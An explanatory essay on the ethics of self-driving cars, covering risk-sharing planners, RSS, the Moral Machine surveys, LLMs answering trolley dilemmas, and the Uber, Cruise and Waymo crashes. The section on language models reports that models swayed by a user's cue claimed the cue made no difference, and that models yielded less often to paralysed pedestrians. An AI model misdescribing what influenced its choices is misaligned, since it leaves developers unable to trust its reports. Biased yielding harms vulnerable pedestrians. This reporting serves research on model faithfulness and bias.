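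Researchers tested three versions of a planner in 683 simulated scenarios. Of these, 547 were at T-junctions and the rest were merges or recorded highway traffic. The egoistic version minimised the risk to the car, as the car estimated it. The altruistic version minimised the risk to other road users, as estimated from their positions, and the collective version minimised the average of the two. Each version also had to stay close to a planned route and speed.

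Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version lowered the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3% and raised the car's own risk by 7.5% to 8.7%. In one T-junction scenario, the collective car let an approaching vehicle pass before turning left, while the egoistic car turned in front of it. Across the T-junction scenarios, the collective car covered only about 1% less distance. The altruistic version did worst overall because it took on a lot of extra risk without consistently making other road users much safer.

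The collective planner was sometimes bolder when other drivers could predict the car well. At one merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap when their uncertainty about the car was low but waited for a wider gap when it was higher, roughly as considerate human drivers do. But Tolksdorf and colleagues set that uncertainty by hand, because models that can estimate it are still at an early stage. A real car would have to work out whether a particular driver had noticed it. The other vehicles didn't react to the car in this study either, and the percentages come from the planner's own risk estimates, not crash counts.

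Tolksdorf and colleagues also summarise an objection by Kirchmair and Paulo (2023), in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, that the Munich planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that these can directly oppose each other. Trajectories A and B show that the principles can conflict, but it is less clear that this is a flaw. The same conflict leads people to disagree about whether to choose A or B, and a published set of weights at least lets them see which principles the planner favours.

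### Ranking the people at risk

In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) propose ethical valence theory, a method that doesn't add everyone's risk together. Under this theory, each road user has a claim on the car not to be harmed, and the claim is stronger if the injury would be worse. Each person also has a *valence*, a rank that reflects how much society wants the car to protect people of that kind. The car then uses a "moral profile" to settle conflicts between the passengers and everyone else. It uses this method only when every available action would endanger someone or break a traffic rule.

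In one hypothetical case, a car carrying a child and two adults must hit an oncoming car, a young pedestrian or a wall. The pedestrian has the highest valence, or rank. Under the risk-averse altruism profile, the car protects the person outside it with the highest valence unless its own passengers would be severely injured. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless someone with a higher valence would be severely injured.

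| Profile | At 15 m/s | At 7.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-averse altruism | Hits the pedestrian | Hits the wall |
| Threshold egoism | Hits the wall | Hits the pedestrian |

At the higher speed, every crash is severe for the people involved. The altruistic car therefore defaults to protecting its passengers and runs over the pedestrian, while the egoistic car hits the wall. At half the speed, hitting the wall would not severely injure the passengers and hitting the pedestrian would not count as severe, so both choices reverse. A buyer who chose "altruism" by name could be badly misled. The outcome also depends heavily on the car's speed, which its ordinary planner had set before the dilemma arose.

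### Does estimating harm discriminate?

Evans and colleagues rank people partly by age in their example, and they admit that their theory discriminates between road users. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving forbids distinctions based on age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. The Munich planner avoids these distinctions, but it still treats people differently according to the type and weight of their vehicle. Critics could say that this is still discrimination, even if it is justified by physics.

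The objection is weak for cyclists and pedestrians. A car leaves a gap to prevent injury, and a cyclist has no car body to protect her, so a wider gap is justified. Anyone who gets on a bike receives the same protection. Evans and colleagues suggest that valences based on vulnerability might satisfy the German rule.

Dividing risk according to vehicle mass is harder to defend. Suppose a 1,500 kg self-driving car can't avoid hitting either a 1,200 kg hatchback or a 2,500 kg SUV, at a closing speed of 10 m/s in both cases. By the formula for Δ*v*, hitting the hatchback changes its velocity by 5.6 m/s and the self-driving car's by 4.4 m/s. Hitting the SUV changes the SUV's velocity by 3.8 m/s and the self-driving car's by 6.3 m/s. If harm depends only on these changes in velocity, a planner that minimises the worst harm will steer towards the hatchback, and so will one that protects only its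 own occupants. People in heavy vehicles gain protection at the expense of people in light ones. The same preference could affect how closely the car passes each of them in normal traffic. The Munich planner's responsibility discount for heavy vehicles would counteract this preference, but the team hasn't tested whether the discount is large enough to offset it.

Leaving out personal features doesn't make the estimates neutral. Evans and colleagues take their thresholds for severe injury in car crashes from data on belted front-seat occupants aged 16 to 55. An 80-year-old could be severely injured well below those speeds, so the car would underestimate her danger. Height also matters, because it affects which part of a pedestrian's body the bonnet strikes. Using age or build to estimate harm would generally give fragile people more protection, which is different from ranking the value of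 their lives. But the German rule, as Evans and colleagues quote it, makes no exception for this use. The car could also misjudge someone's age.

More detailed harm estimates can also reward the wrong behaviour. In a 2014 example from Noah Goodall, a car must hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Minimising harm means hitting the rider with the helmet, which punishes that rider for being careful. Hitting the other would amount to enforcing helmet rules. A car that passed closer to cyclists wearing helmets would also penalise caution, though less severely. Broad categories such as "cyclist" therefore seem preferable to detailed ones, even though they make the harm estimate less accurate.

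### How far behind is safe?

A planner can also start from what other people may reasonably expect of a driver. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), from the driving-technology company Mobileye, takes this approach. Its Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics. No car can guarantee that others won't crash into it, so RSS aims only to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It has five rules: don't hit the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where visibility is poor, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

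For the first rule, the minimum gap to the car ahead is

*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)² / 2*b* − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / 2*B*

The rear car travels at *v*<sub>r</sub> and the front car at *v*<sub>f</sub>. The formula assumes the worst case within set limits. The front car brakes at *B*, while the rear car accelerates at *a* for a response time *ρ* and then brakes at only *b*. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it brakes, the third is its braking distance, and the last is how far the front car travels while stopping. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

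In one example, two cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during a response time of 1 second and then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The required gap is 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25, or about 63 metres. If the designers assume that the front car will brake at no more than 6 m/s², the last term rises to 33.3 and the gap falls to about 54 metres.

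Those nine metres reflect a value judgement. If the front car does brake at 8 m/s², and everything else goes as badly as the formula allows, the rear car hits it at about 8 m/s, or 29 km/h. The people in front share this risk, though they didn't choose the gap. To allow for the front car stopping instantly, the rear car would need a gap of about 88 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that driving this defensively would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They think regulators should set the formula's values.

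The rear car's own braking makes an even larger difference. Assuming it brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, with the car ahead again braking at 8, cuts the gap from 63 metres to about 41, almost exactly what the two-second rule gives at this speed. That gap is enough on a dry road if the car can brake that hard. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) argues that such conditions vary so much that guaranteeing safety is difficult without making the car too cautious to be useful. *VLM-CASE* (2026) addresses part of the problem by tying the assumed braking to the road surface and adding distance when the car's sensors have a poor view.

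*SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how traffic will move, infers RSS values such as braking limits from recorded driving. This makes the values more realistic, but it could also turn drivers' bad habits into a standard. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) says the line RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving is social, because it depends on what a society accepts. Recordings can show where drivers draw that line, but not whether other road users accept it.

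RSS also gives less guidance on who should bear a risk than on who is to blame for it. In Lin's example, the fifth rule requires the car to avoid the truck unless doing so would cause another crash. Whether the car should move aside then depends on whether that counts as *causing* the truck to hit the children. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) makes a related criticism, that RSS can assign responsibility wrongly when a car departs from the prescribed response and somebody benefits.

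### What companies disclose

Mobileye's *Responsibility Sensitive Safety* explains the five rules to the public and reports that a Chinese industry alliance has approved a standard based on RSS. It doesn't give the braking values that Mobileye's cars use. As the example shows, these values can change the gap by more than 20 metres.

The company's 2017 paper also describes a planner that uses reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to estimate the long-term value of manoeuvres such as overtaking a car on the left. The planner considers at most 10,000 trajectories at a time. RSS limits what this planner may do, and would limit any other planner in the same way. Outsiders can therefore learn from the published rules which manoeuvres the car must avoid, but the choice among the permitted ones depends on values that the software has learned.

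Tesla and the British company Wayve have developed end-to-end systems, in which a neural network learns to turn camera images almost directly into a path or driving commands, largely by imitating human drivers. No line of code sets how much a cyclist's risk counts against a passenger's. The network learns a tradeoff from its examples and any corrections its trainers make, and the company may not know what that tradeoff is. If the drivers in the examples squeezed past cyclists, the network will probably do so too unless someone notices and corrects it.

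Outsiders could measure how a self-driving car divides risk among road users with a counterfactual swap test, which replaces a cyclist with a slow van on the same simulated road and compares the car's speed and passing distance. A harm formula like the Munich team's could then estimate the risk to each person. Regulators could ask any company for these measurements without examining how its software works.

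## Unavoidable crashes and what the public would choose

Sometimes a self-driving car will hit somebody whichever way it steers. Ethicists usually approach such crashes through the trolley problem, which the philosopher Philippa Foot introduced in 1967. A runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think diverting it is permissible. In a later version, the bystander can stop the trolley only by pushing a large man off a bridge into its path. Most people think that is wrong, even though one person again dies and five live.

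Foot was writing about abortion, and LaCroix explains that she used trolleys because people have fewer fixed opinions about them. She asked what moral difference could explain people's reactions to such cases, and suggested that the duty not to harm someone usually outweighs the duty to help. Researchers who applied the problem to cars asked instead what the machine should do. In their version, a programmer makes the choice long before the crash, and the person who dies may be the one who bought the car.

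### Cars that people approve of but won't buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys of US residents. In the first, 76% of 182 people thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. The number of pedestrians saved mattered a lot to respondents. In the second survey, average approval of the sacrifice was 23% when it would save only one pedestrian.

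People were less willing to buy such a car. In the third survey, they imagined riding with someone else, such as a relative, and rated how likely they were to buy each kind of car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice the respondent and their relative to save more people, even though the same respondents still thought the sacrifice was moral.

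Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Each buyer is tempted to choose a car that protects its passengers, although fewer people would die if nobody did. Governments sometimes solve such problems by law, as with compulsory vaccination, but respondents disliked that idea too. Their median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without a law requiring it to minimise casualties and 21 with one. If such a law kept many people in more dangerous human-driven cars, it could cause more deaths than it prevented.

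These answers were about a product that nobody could buy yet, and the researchers warned that the attitudes might not last. *What might matter in autonomous cars adoption* (2018) also cautions against drawing early conclusions from such surveys. Robotaxis have since changed the question, because their passengers don't buy the car or choose its programming and can only decide whether to get in. The company chooses the programming, and it has a commercial reason to make passengers feel safe because they pay for the ride and pedestrians don't.

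### The ethical knob

If people won't accept a car that might sacrifice them, perhaps they should set its priorities themselves. Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017), in *The Ethical Knob*, imagine a control with three settings. An altruistic car always sacrifices its passengers to save others, an egoistic car does the reverse, and an impartial car minimises deaths.

Since a car can only estimate the chance that someone will die, they also describe a continuous knob. The passenger gives their own life a weight *x* between 0 and 1, and other people's lives get 1 − *x*. For each option, the car multiplies the weight of the person at risk by their probability of death, then chooses the option with the lower result. Suppose *x* is 0.6, swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and going straight has a 90% chance of killing a pedestrian. Swerving scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 and going straight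 scores 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's chance of dying is only 70%, going straight scores 0.28 and the car goes straight, although an impartial car would still swerve. At *x* = 0.95, the car would accept the certain death of a pedestrian to spare its passenger a 10% risk of dying.

The main argument for the knob is legal. The defence of necessity may excuse a driver who kills a pedestrian to save their own life. It may not cover a program that makes the same choice, because the programmer isn't in danger. Contissa and colleagues think no legal system would accept a program that kills several people to save one. They argue that letting the passenger choose makes the defence available again, because the passenger's own life is at stake.

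Timing is a problem for this argument. They say necessity requires a present danger and a proportionate response, but someone who turns a knob before leaving home isn't yet in danger. They also accept that the law would have to limit how selfish a setting can be, and that a manufacturer who allowed an illegal setting would be liable too.

Judging by the surveys, many people would turn the knob towards egoism. This strengthens Gogoll and Müller's case for one mandatory setting, because nearly everyone who rides in a car is sometimes a pedestrian too. But somebody would have to choose that setting.

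### The Moral Machine

In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) surveyed the public through a game-like website launched in June 2016. The site went viral, and by December 2017 about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories had made 39.6 million decisions. Each dilemma showed a self-driving car that was certain to kill one of two groups, and users clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five characters, drawn from a set of 20 that included a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal and a dog.

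The dilemmas varied nine attributes:

- humans or pets
- more characters or fewer
- young or old
- women or men
- fit or overweight
- higher or lower social status
- pedestrians or passengers
- crossing legally or illegally
- staying on course or swerving

Each session had 13 dilemmas. One was completely random, and the other 12 focused on the first six attributes, with two dilemmas for each. The website randomised the last three attributes in every dilemma.

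To measure how much each attribute mattered, the researchers calculated its *average marginal component effect*. For age, this is the probability that people spared the young characters minus the probability that they spared the old ones, which came to 0.49. In a straight choice between a young group and an old one, that corresponds to sparing the young about 75% of the time and the old about 25%. Other attributes, such as who was in the car, may have decided any single choice, but the website varied them independently, so their influence should balance out over millions of choices. The figure would be the same whether three-quarters of people always saved the young or everybody did so three-quarters of the time.

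The three strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. People also favoured women over men, as well as those who were fit, had higher status or crossed legally. They only weakly preferred saving pedestrians over passengers and staying on course over swerving. Of all the characters, they spared babies in strollers most often, and they spared criminals less often than dogs.

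The researchers then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preferences for saving the young and people of high status were much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also cared less about saving humans over pets and more about saving women and the fit. Users from countries with more economic inequality more strongly preferred to save people of high status.

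The users chose to take part, so they weren't a representative sample. Most of those who answered a survey about their background were male, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Reweighting the American answers to match the US population changed neither the direction nor the order of the effects, except for the weak one about pedestrians and passengers. This is reassuring for the US results, but reweighting can't correct for whatever draws people to a game about fatal crashes. The dilemmas also left out any uncertainty about who the people were and who would die.

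### An option to treat everyone equally

The Moral Machine's dilemmas gave users no way to say that a car should ignore age or sex. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) suspected that this produced many of the preferences the Moral Machine recorded. They directly asked 2,352 people, roughly representative of the US and UK, how cars should be programmed. Half had to favor one group, while the other half could also choose to treat both groups equally.

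Participants who had to choose which group to save gave much the same answers as the Moral Machine's users. For example, 87.7% saved women over men. When participants could choose to treat both groups equally, 97.9% did so for men and women, and about 80% did so for children and elderly people. Equal treatment was the most common answer to every question except whether to save more people or fewer. In another study, 89.9% preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of people, to one that also considered who those people were.

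Awad and colleagues replied that the wording had made equality too attractive. The first two options mentioned killing and the third didn't, although one could just as accurately describe it as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this objection. In a further study, they reworded the third option to say that the car would decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness and status. But support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions, and 53.1% now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

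The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who, after playing, set a slider for each attribute, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Equal treatment was the most common answer for sex, fitness and social status, but not for age or obeying the law. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's earlier choices, which may have kept some people's answers close to those choices, although more than 99% of users moved at least one slider.

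The two teams' results agree more than their exchange suggests. Both found that people want a car to save the larger number and, when given the option, to ignore sex, fitness and status. The results differ mainly on age and on people who break the law. On age, Germany's ban on weighing personal traits matches the preference of Bigman and Gray's respondents.

### Putting the dilemmas to language models

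Researchers have since put the same dilemmas to large language models (LLMs), which the car industry is considering for tasks such as interpreting traffic and planning. A typical prompt, in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), describes a car with failed brakes. The car can either kill a large man, a male executive, a male doctor and a boy, or swerve and kill their female counterparts. The model must choose the better case without explaining why.

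Early results showed models exaggerating human preferences. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (Zaim bin Ahmad and Takemoto, 2024) tested 52 models. GPT-4's preference for saving more lives was above 0.9, compared with about 0.6 in people, and its preference for saving pedestrians over passengers was 0.5, compared with 0.1. Updates could also reverse a preference. One version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash strongly favoured passengers (0.7), and the next favoured pedestrians just as strongly.

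Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, extended this to 75 model configurations and measured each one's distance from the human average, treating its nine effects as coordinates. Larger models were closer, but a tenfold increase in size cut the distance by only about 21%. At that rate, halving the distance would take a model roughly a thousand times larger. Reasoning at length before answering also reduced the distance, especially in smaller models. LaCroix's objection to scoring machines against survey answers applies here too, because the human average comes mostly from Western users of the website and includes their preference for executives over homeless people.

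Models' answers also depend on how someone asks the question. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), models agree well with people in some languages and poorly in others. In *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), telling models to be altruistic raised the share of trolley cases in which they intervened to 76%. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues asked five models, including GPT-5.2, which of two groups to save from death (*Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, 2026). Adding a short cue, such as a remark that the user would prefer one group, moved the choices by 15 percentage points on average, compared with 1.1 points from repeating the question.

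Some cues backfired. When DeepSeek had to choose between five young people and six old ones, it normally saved the old, but a cue urging it to save the old made it save the young in six of eight trials. In 78% of the cases where a cue had significantly backfired, the model's output referred to the cue but described it as having made no difference. Developers therefore can't find out what influences a model just by asking it.

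Bias against particular groups varies by model. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) reports that several models put men at a disadvantage in moral dilemmas, as people tend to do in footbridge cases. Bias in ordinary driving is more worrying because it could affect people on every trip. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding* (2026), models decided whether a car should stop for a pedestrian, and all of them stopped less often for people described as paralysed. Qwen-3 stopped for them only 10% of the time, compared with a median of about 70% across its decisions.

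Forced choices are a problem here too. The models in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) often refused to answer such dilemmas at first, which may have been more sensible than the answers researchers went on to measure. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a compromise and a reframed option to 307 other moral dilemmas, and people chose one of the two about 60% of the time. But neither people nor models often chose them in safety dilemmas taken from film plots, so an extra option doesn't always change the answer when lives are at stake.

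### Are trolley cases relevant to real cars?

Many philosophers doubt that trolley cases are a good guide to programming self-driving cars. Like Geisslinger and colleagues, Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids object that the cases treat outcomes as certain. They add that the cases ignore legal responsibility, which the people who program cars may bear. Johannes Himmelreich sees a tension in the cases, because the car must have too little control to avoid a crash but enough to determine whom it hits.

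Roff (2018), in *The folly of trolleys*, bases her objection on how the software is likely to work. A car makes a long series of decisions from incomplete sensor data rather than a single choice. If it learns by trial and error, it would have to practise such dilemmas hundreds or thousands of times. Its trainers would first have to tell it which outcome was right, and people disagree about that.

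Geoff Keeling and Patrick Lin both defend the thought experiments. As Roff summarizes Lin's argument, an artificial case isolates questions that are hard to separate in real crashes, such as whether the number of lives at stake matters and whether killing is worse than letting someone die. Lin adds that programmers, unlike a driver in an emergency, have time to get the answer right. Awad and colleagues answer the objection that such crashes are rare by arguing that a rule is needed however seldom it applies. Nobody knows how often human drivers face these dilemmas, partly because some die in the crash and can't report what happened.

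The rarity of real dilemmas still affects which rule is best, because software makes mistakes. Suppose a fleet of cars meets one real dilemma a year in which sacrificing a passenger would save five pedestrians, and its sensors falsely detect ten more, perhaps because they mistake shadows for people. A rule that always sacrifices the passenger would kill eleven passengers to save five pedestrians. Braking hard and staying in the lane would kill fewer people, even though it would be the wrong choice in the one real dilemma if only numbers matter. So a trolley case can't determine which rule a car should follow. It can still help people decide whether numbers should count. This calculation assumes they should, and the question also matters when a car divides risk in everyday traffic.

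### Can a majority justify a rule?

Awad has described the Moral Machine as purely descriptive. But LaCroix points out that a month after publishing the results, Awad and two co-authors helped propose a voting-based system that would settle ethical dilemmas by combining people's opinions. Hubert Etienne objects that such a system rests on social acceptability rather than fairness or rightness, and that opinions about these dilemmas may be unstable. In the surveys, people's answers did change with the options, the wording and whether they pictured themselves in the car.

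Stable preferences could still be unjust. If manufacturers adapted their cars to local opinion, poor pedestrians would be in the most danger in countries where inequality is already greatest. Democracies settle moral disputes by voting, but they usually allow public debate first and protect some rights from the majority. People playing an online game have had no such debate and have no reason to think their clicks will bind anyone.

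Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers should necessarily follow public preferences. They want policymakers to know what those preferences are, so that a government that gives children no special status can explain why before a self-driving car kills a child. This is a sensible use of the data because it lets policymakers predict which rules will cause outrage without treating outrage as proof that a rule is wrong.

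Another way to justify a rule is to ask what people would accept if they didn't know which person in the crash they would be, an idea that comes from Rawls. Derek Leben uses it to argue that a car should protect whoever would be worst off. Contissa and colleagues test his rule on a car that can go straight, with a 90% chance of killing one pedestrian, or swerve, with a 60% chance of killing each of three passers-by. Leben's rule makes the car swerve, because nobody then faces a risk above 60%. But someone with an equal chance of being any of the four would have a 45% chance of dying if the car swerved and 22.5% if it went straight.

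Going straight is therefore the better choice for someone who doesn't know which position they will be in. The same reasoning doesn't support favouring executives over homeless people, however many users prefer it. But it assumes that everyone is equally likely to be in each position, which isn't true on real roads. People who can't afford a car are more often on foot, so a rule that is fair behind Rawls's veil of ignorance may still expose them to more than their share of the danger.

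## What real crashes and traffic violations show

In the two self-driving crashes that investigators have documented most closely, neither car had to choose between victims. In one, the software recognized that a woman was crossing the road too late to avoid hitting her. In the other, the car drove on with a woman trapped underneath. Engineers had made the important choices much earlier, when they decided how certain the software must be before it brakes hard and what it should do after a collision.

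### One second in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing on public roads, with one employee behind the wheel, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The sensors first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was just over 100 metres away and the car was travelling at 44 mph.

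| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle or unknown, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
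| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time Uber's software changed its label for the woman, it discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. When a label lasted, the software assumed she was a vehicle or a bicycle following the lane. It never labelled her a pedestrian. Even with that label, it might not have predicted that she would cross, because away from a crosswalk it could make that prediction only by tracking a pedestrian steadily. Uber's test cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and their operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing mid-block.

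By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer steer around the pedestrian, and stopping in time would have taken harder braking than the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed. The software then held off braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay, which it called action suppression, because it worried about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, although nothing alerted the operator that it had begun. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could still prevent a crash. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, since Uber hadn't designed it to brake hard merely to soften an impact.

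The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that it would have hit her at about 23 mph if it had braked immediately, at 7 m/s² and with the faster build-up in braking that Uber later allowed.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking during autonomous driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. All 20 assumed that the car's sensors worked perfectly.

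That left the operator, who was looking down at her phone for most of the last six seconds. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one.

### False alarms and missed hazards

Uber's worry about false alarms was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for every doubtful object can hurt its passengers or be hit from behind. In the 18 months before Herzberg's death, Uber's test cars had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB's figures don't show how many of those 25 followed needless braking.

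The tradeoff can be written as a threshold. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a detected object is a person in the car's path, and that hitting a person is *M* times as bad as a needless emergency stop. If braking would prevent the collision, it is the better choice whenever

*p* > 1 / (*M* + 1)

With *M* at 100, the car should brake on a chance of about 1%, even though 99 of every 100 such stops would be unnecessary. With *M* at 1,000, the threshold falls to about 0.1%. Waiting for better evidence can reduce unnecessary stops, but a car at 43 mph travels 19 metres each second.

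Needless braking mostly endangers people in the car and behind it, while late braking endangers whoever is in front. When Uber chose to delay braking, it shifted risk from the people in its car and the traffic behind it to people crossing the road.

Better engineering can reduce both errors. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, let the car brake hard to soften an impact, kept Volvo's system switched on and made the software keep a record of an object's movements when its label changed. In Uber's simulation of the same crash, the new software started braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber reported no rise in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, which gives a car more time to confirm a hazard. It is unknown whether the result would have held at 45 mph.

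### Pulling over in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal when oncoming traffic blocked her way and a human-driven Nissan hit her. The impact sent her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what the robotaxi did from two reports that Cruise commissioned.

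The robotaxi had been tracking her for more than half a minute. While she crossed its lane, it sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the software predicted that she would be out of the lane by the time it arrived. It then predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it didn't account for the possibility that two other road users might hit each other. When she landed in its lane, about 6.5 metres ahead, the car could have avoided her by braking immediately. It sent its first braking command half a second later, hit her at 18.6 mph and ran over her with a front wheel.

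The Cruise car stopped, then set off again about a twentieth of a second later. Cruise had programmed its cars to pull over after some collisions, to reach what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition". The collision detector had wrongly registered a side impact, so the car headed for the kerb and dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph. It halted because her body was making a wheel slip, which the software treated as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise, it might have gone on for 30 metres. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving.

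Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision between two cars, because a vehicle left in the lane blocks traffic and could cause another crash. Stranded robotaxis had already obstructed San Francisco's streets, and Koopman suggests that criticism of this may have influenced the design. But in this crash, a rule that saves a little delay after ordinary collisions caused terrible harm. Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff after any collision and not move until the system knows where every pedestrian is, including anyone under the car. That would have delayed other drivers by a few minutes at most. According to Cruise's own technical report, an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and not driven on without investigating.

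### School buses and a school street

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out. In September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta. A media report led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, to open an investigation (NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). Waymo updated its software and said that every affected car had the fix by 17 November. It filed a recall in December, which covered 3,067 vehicles according to the National Transportation Safety Board.

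Most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, so on 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 documented violations in Austin and 6 in Atlanta. In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

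The software wasn't always the weak point. In another Austin case, on 12 January 2026, a robotaxi was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus, and it sent a remote assistant the question "Is this a school bus with active signals?" (Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026)). The assistant mistakenly let the car pass the bus, according to School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026). But Waymo had designed a system in which one person's wrong answer could set a correctly stopped car moving. A safer design would require stronger evidence for going than for waiting, because waiting unnecessarily delays the passengers by a minute, while going wrongly may endanger a child in front of the car.

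Waymo's chief safety officer replied that none of the incidents had involved a collision and that he was confident its cars did better than human drivers around school buses (Claims Journal's *Waymo Probed by US Safety Agency Over Austin School Bus Mishaps* (2026)). He may be right, since human drivers pass stopped buses too, but checking this would require knowing how many stopped buses Waymo's cars and human drivers each encountered and how many they passed.

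A Waymo robotaxi hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), she got out of a car in a queue and hurried into the road between two stopped vehicles. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph. It braked but still hit her, causing minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended only about 12 metres back.

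The NTSB has published only preliminary findings and has not yet determined a cause. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA said it would examine whether the car had shown appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time. Keeping to the speed limit doesn't by itself show appropriate caution. Braking at 7 m/s², a car needs about 4.1 metres to stop from 17 mph and 1.4 metres from 10 mph, plus the distance it covers before the brakes take effect. Mobileye's RSS rules require care where visibility is poor, but someone still has to decide how slowly a car should pass a line of vehicles that may hide a child. This robotaxi was empty after dropping off its passenger, so going slower would have delayed hardly anyone.

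### Gaps in incident reports

Investigators could show the effect of Uber's one-second delay because they had the car's logs, its design rules and simulations of the alternatives. Most incident reports contain far less. In July 2026 a car making a U-turn in Miami Beach hit a cyclist, whose bicycle then slid into a stationary Waymo. Waymo had to report the crash because the cyclist went to hospital, and the public version of the report leaves out the exact date and the streets (The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*). Anyone who only counted reports would blame the robotaxi for such a crash.

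Crash counts can also make a company look safer than it is. Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its vehicle from its safety comparison, because police data on human drivers exclude them too. If a robotaxi startles another driver into swerving and hitting someone else, the comparison won't include that crash.

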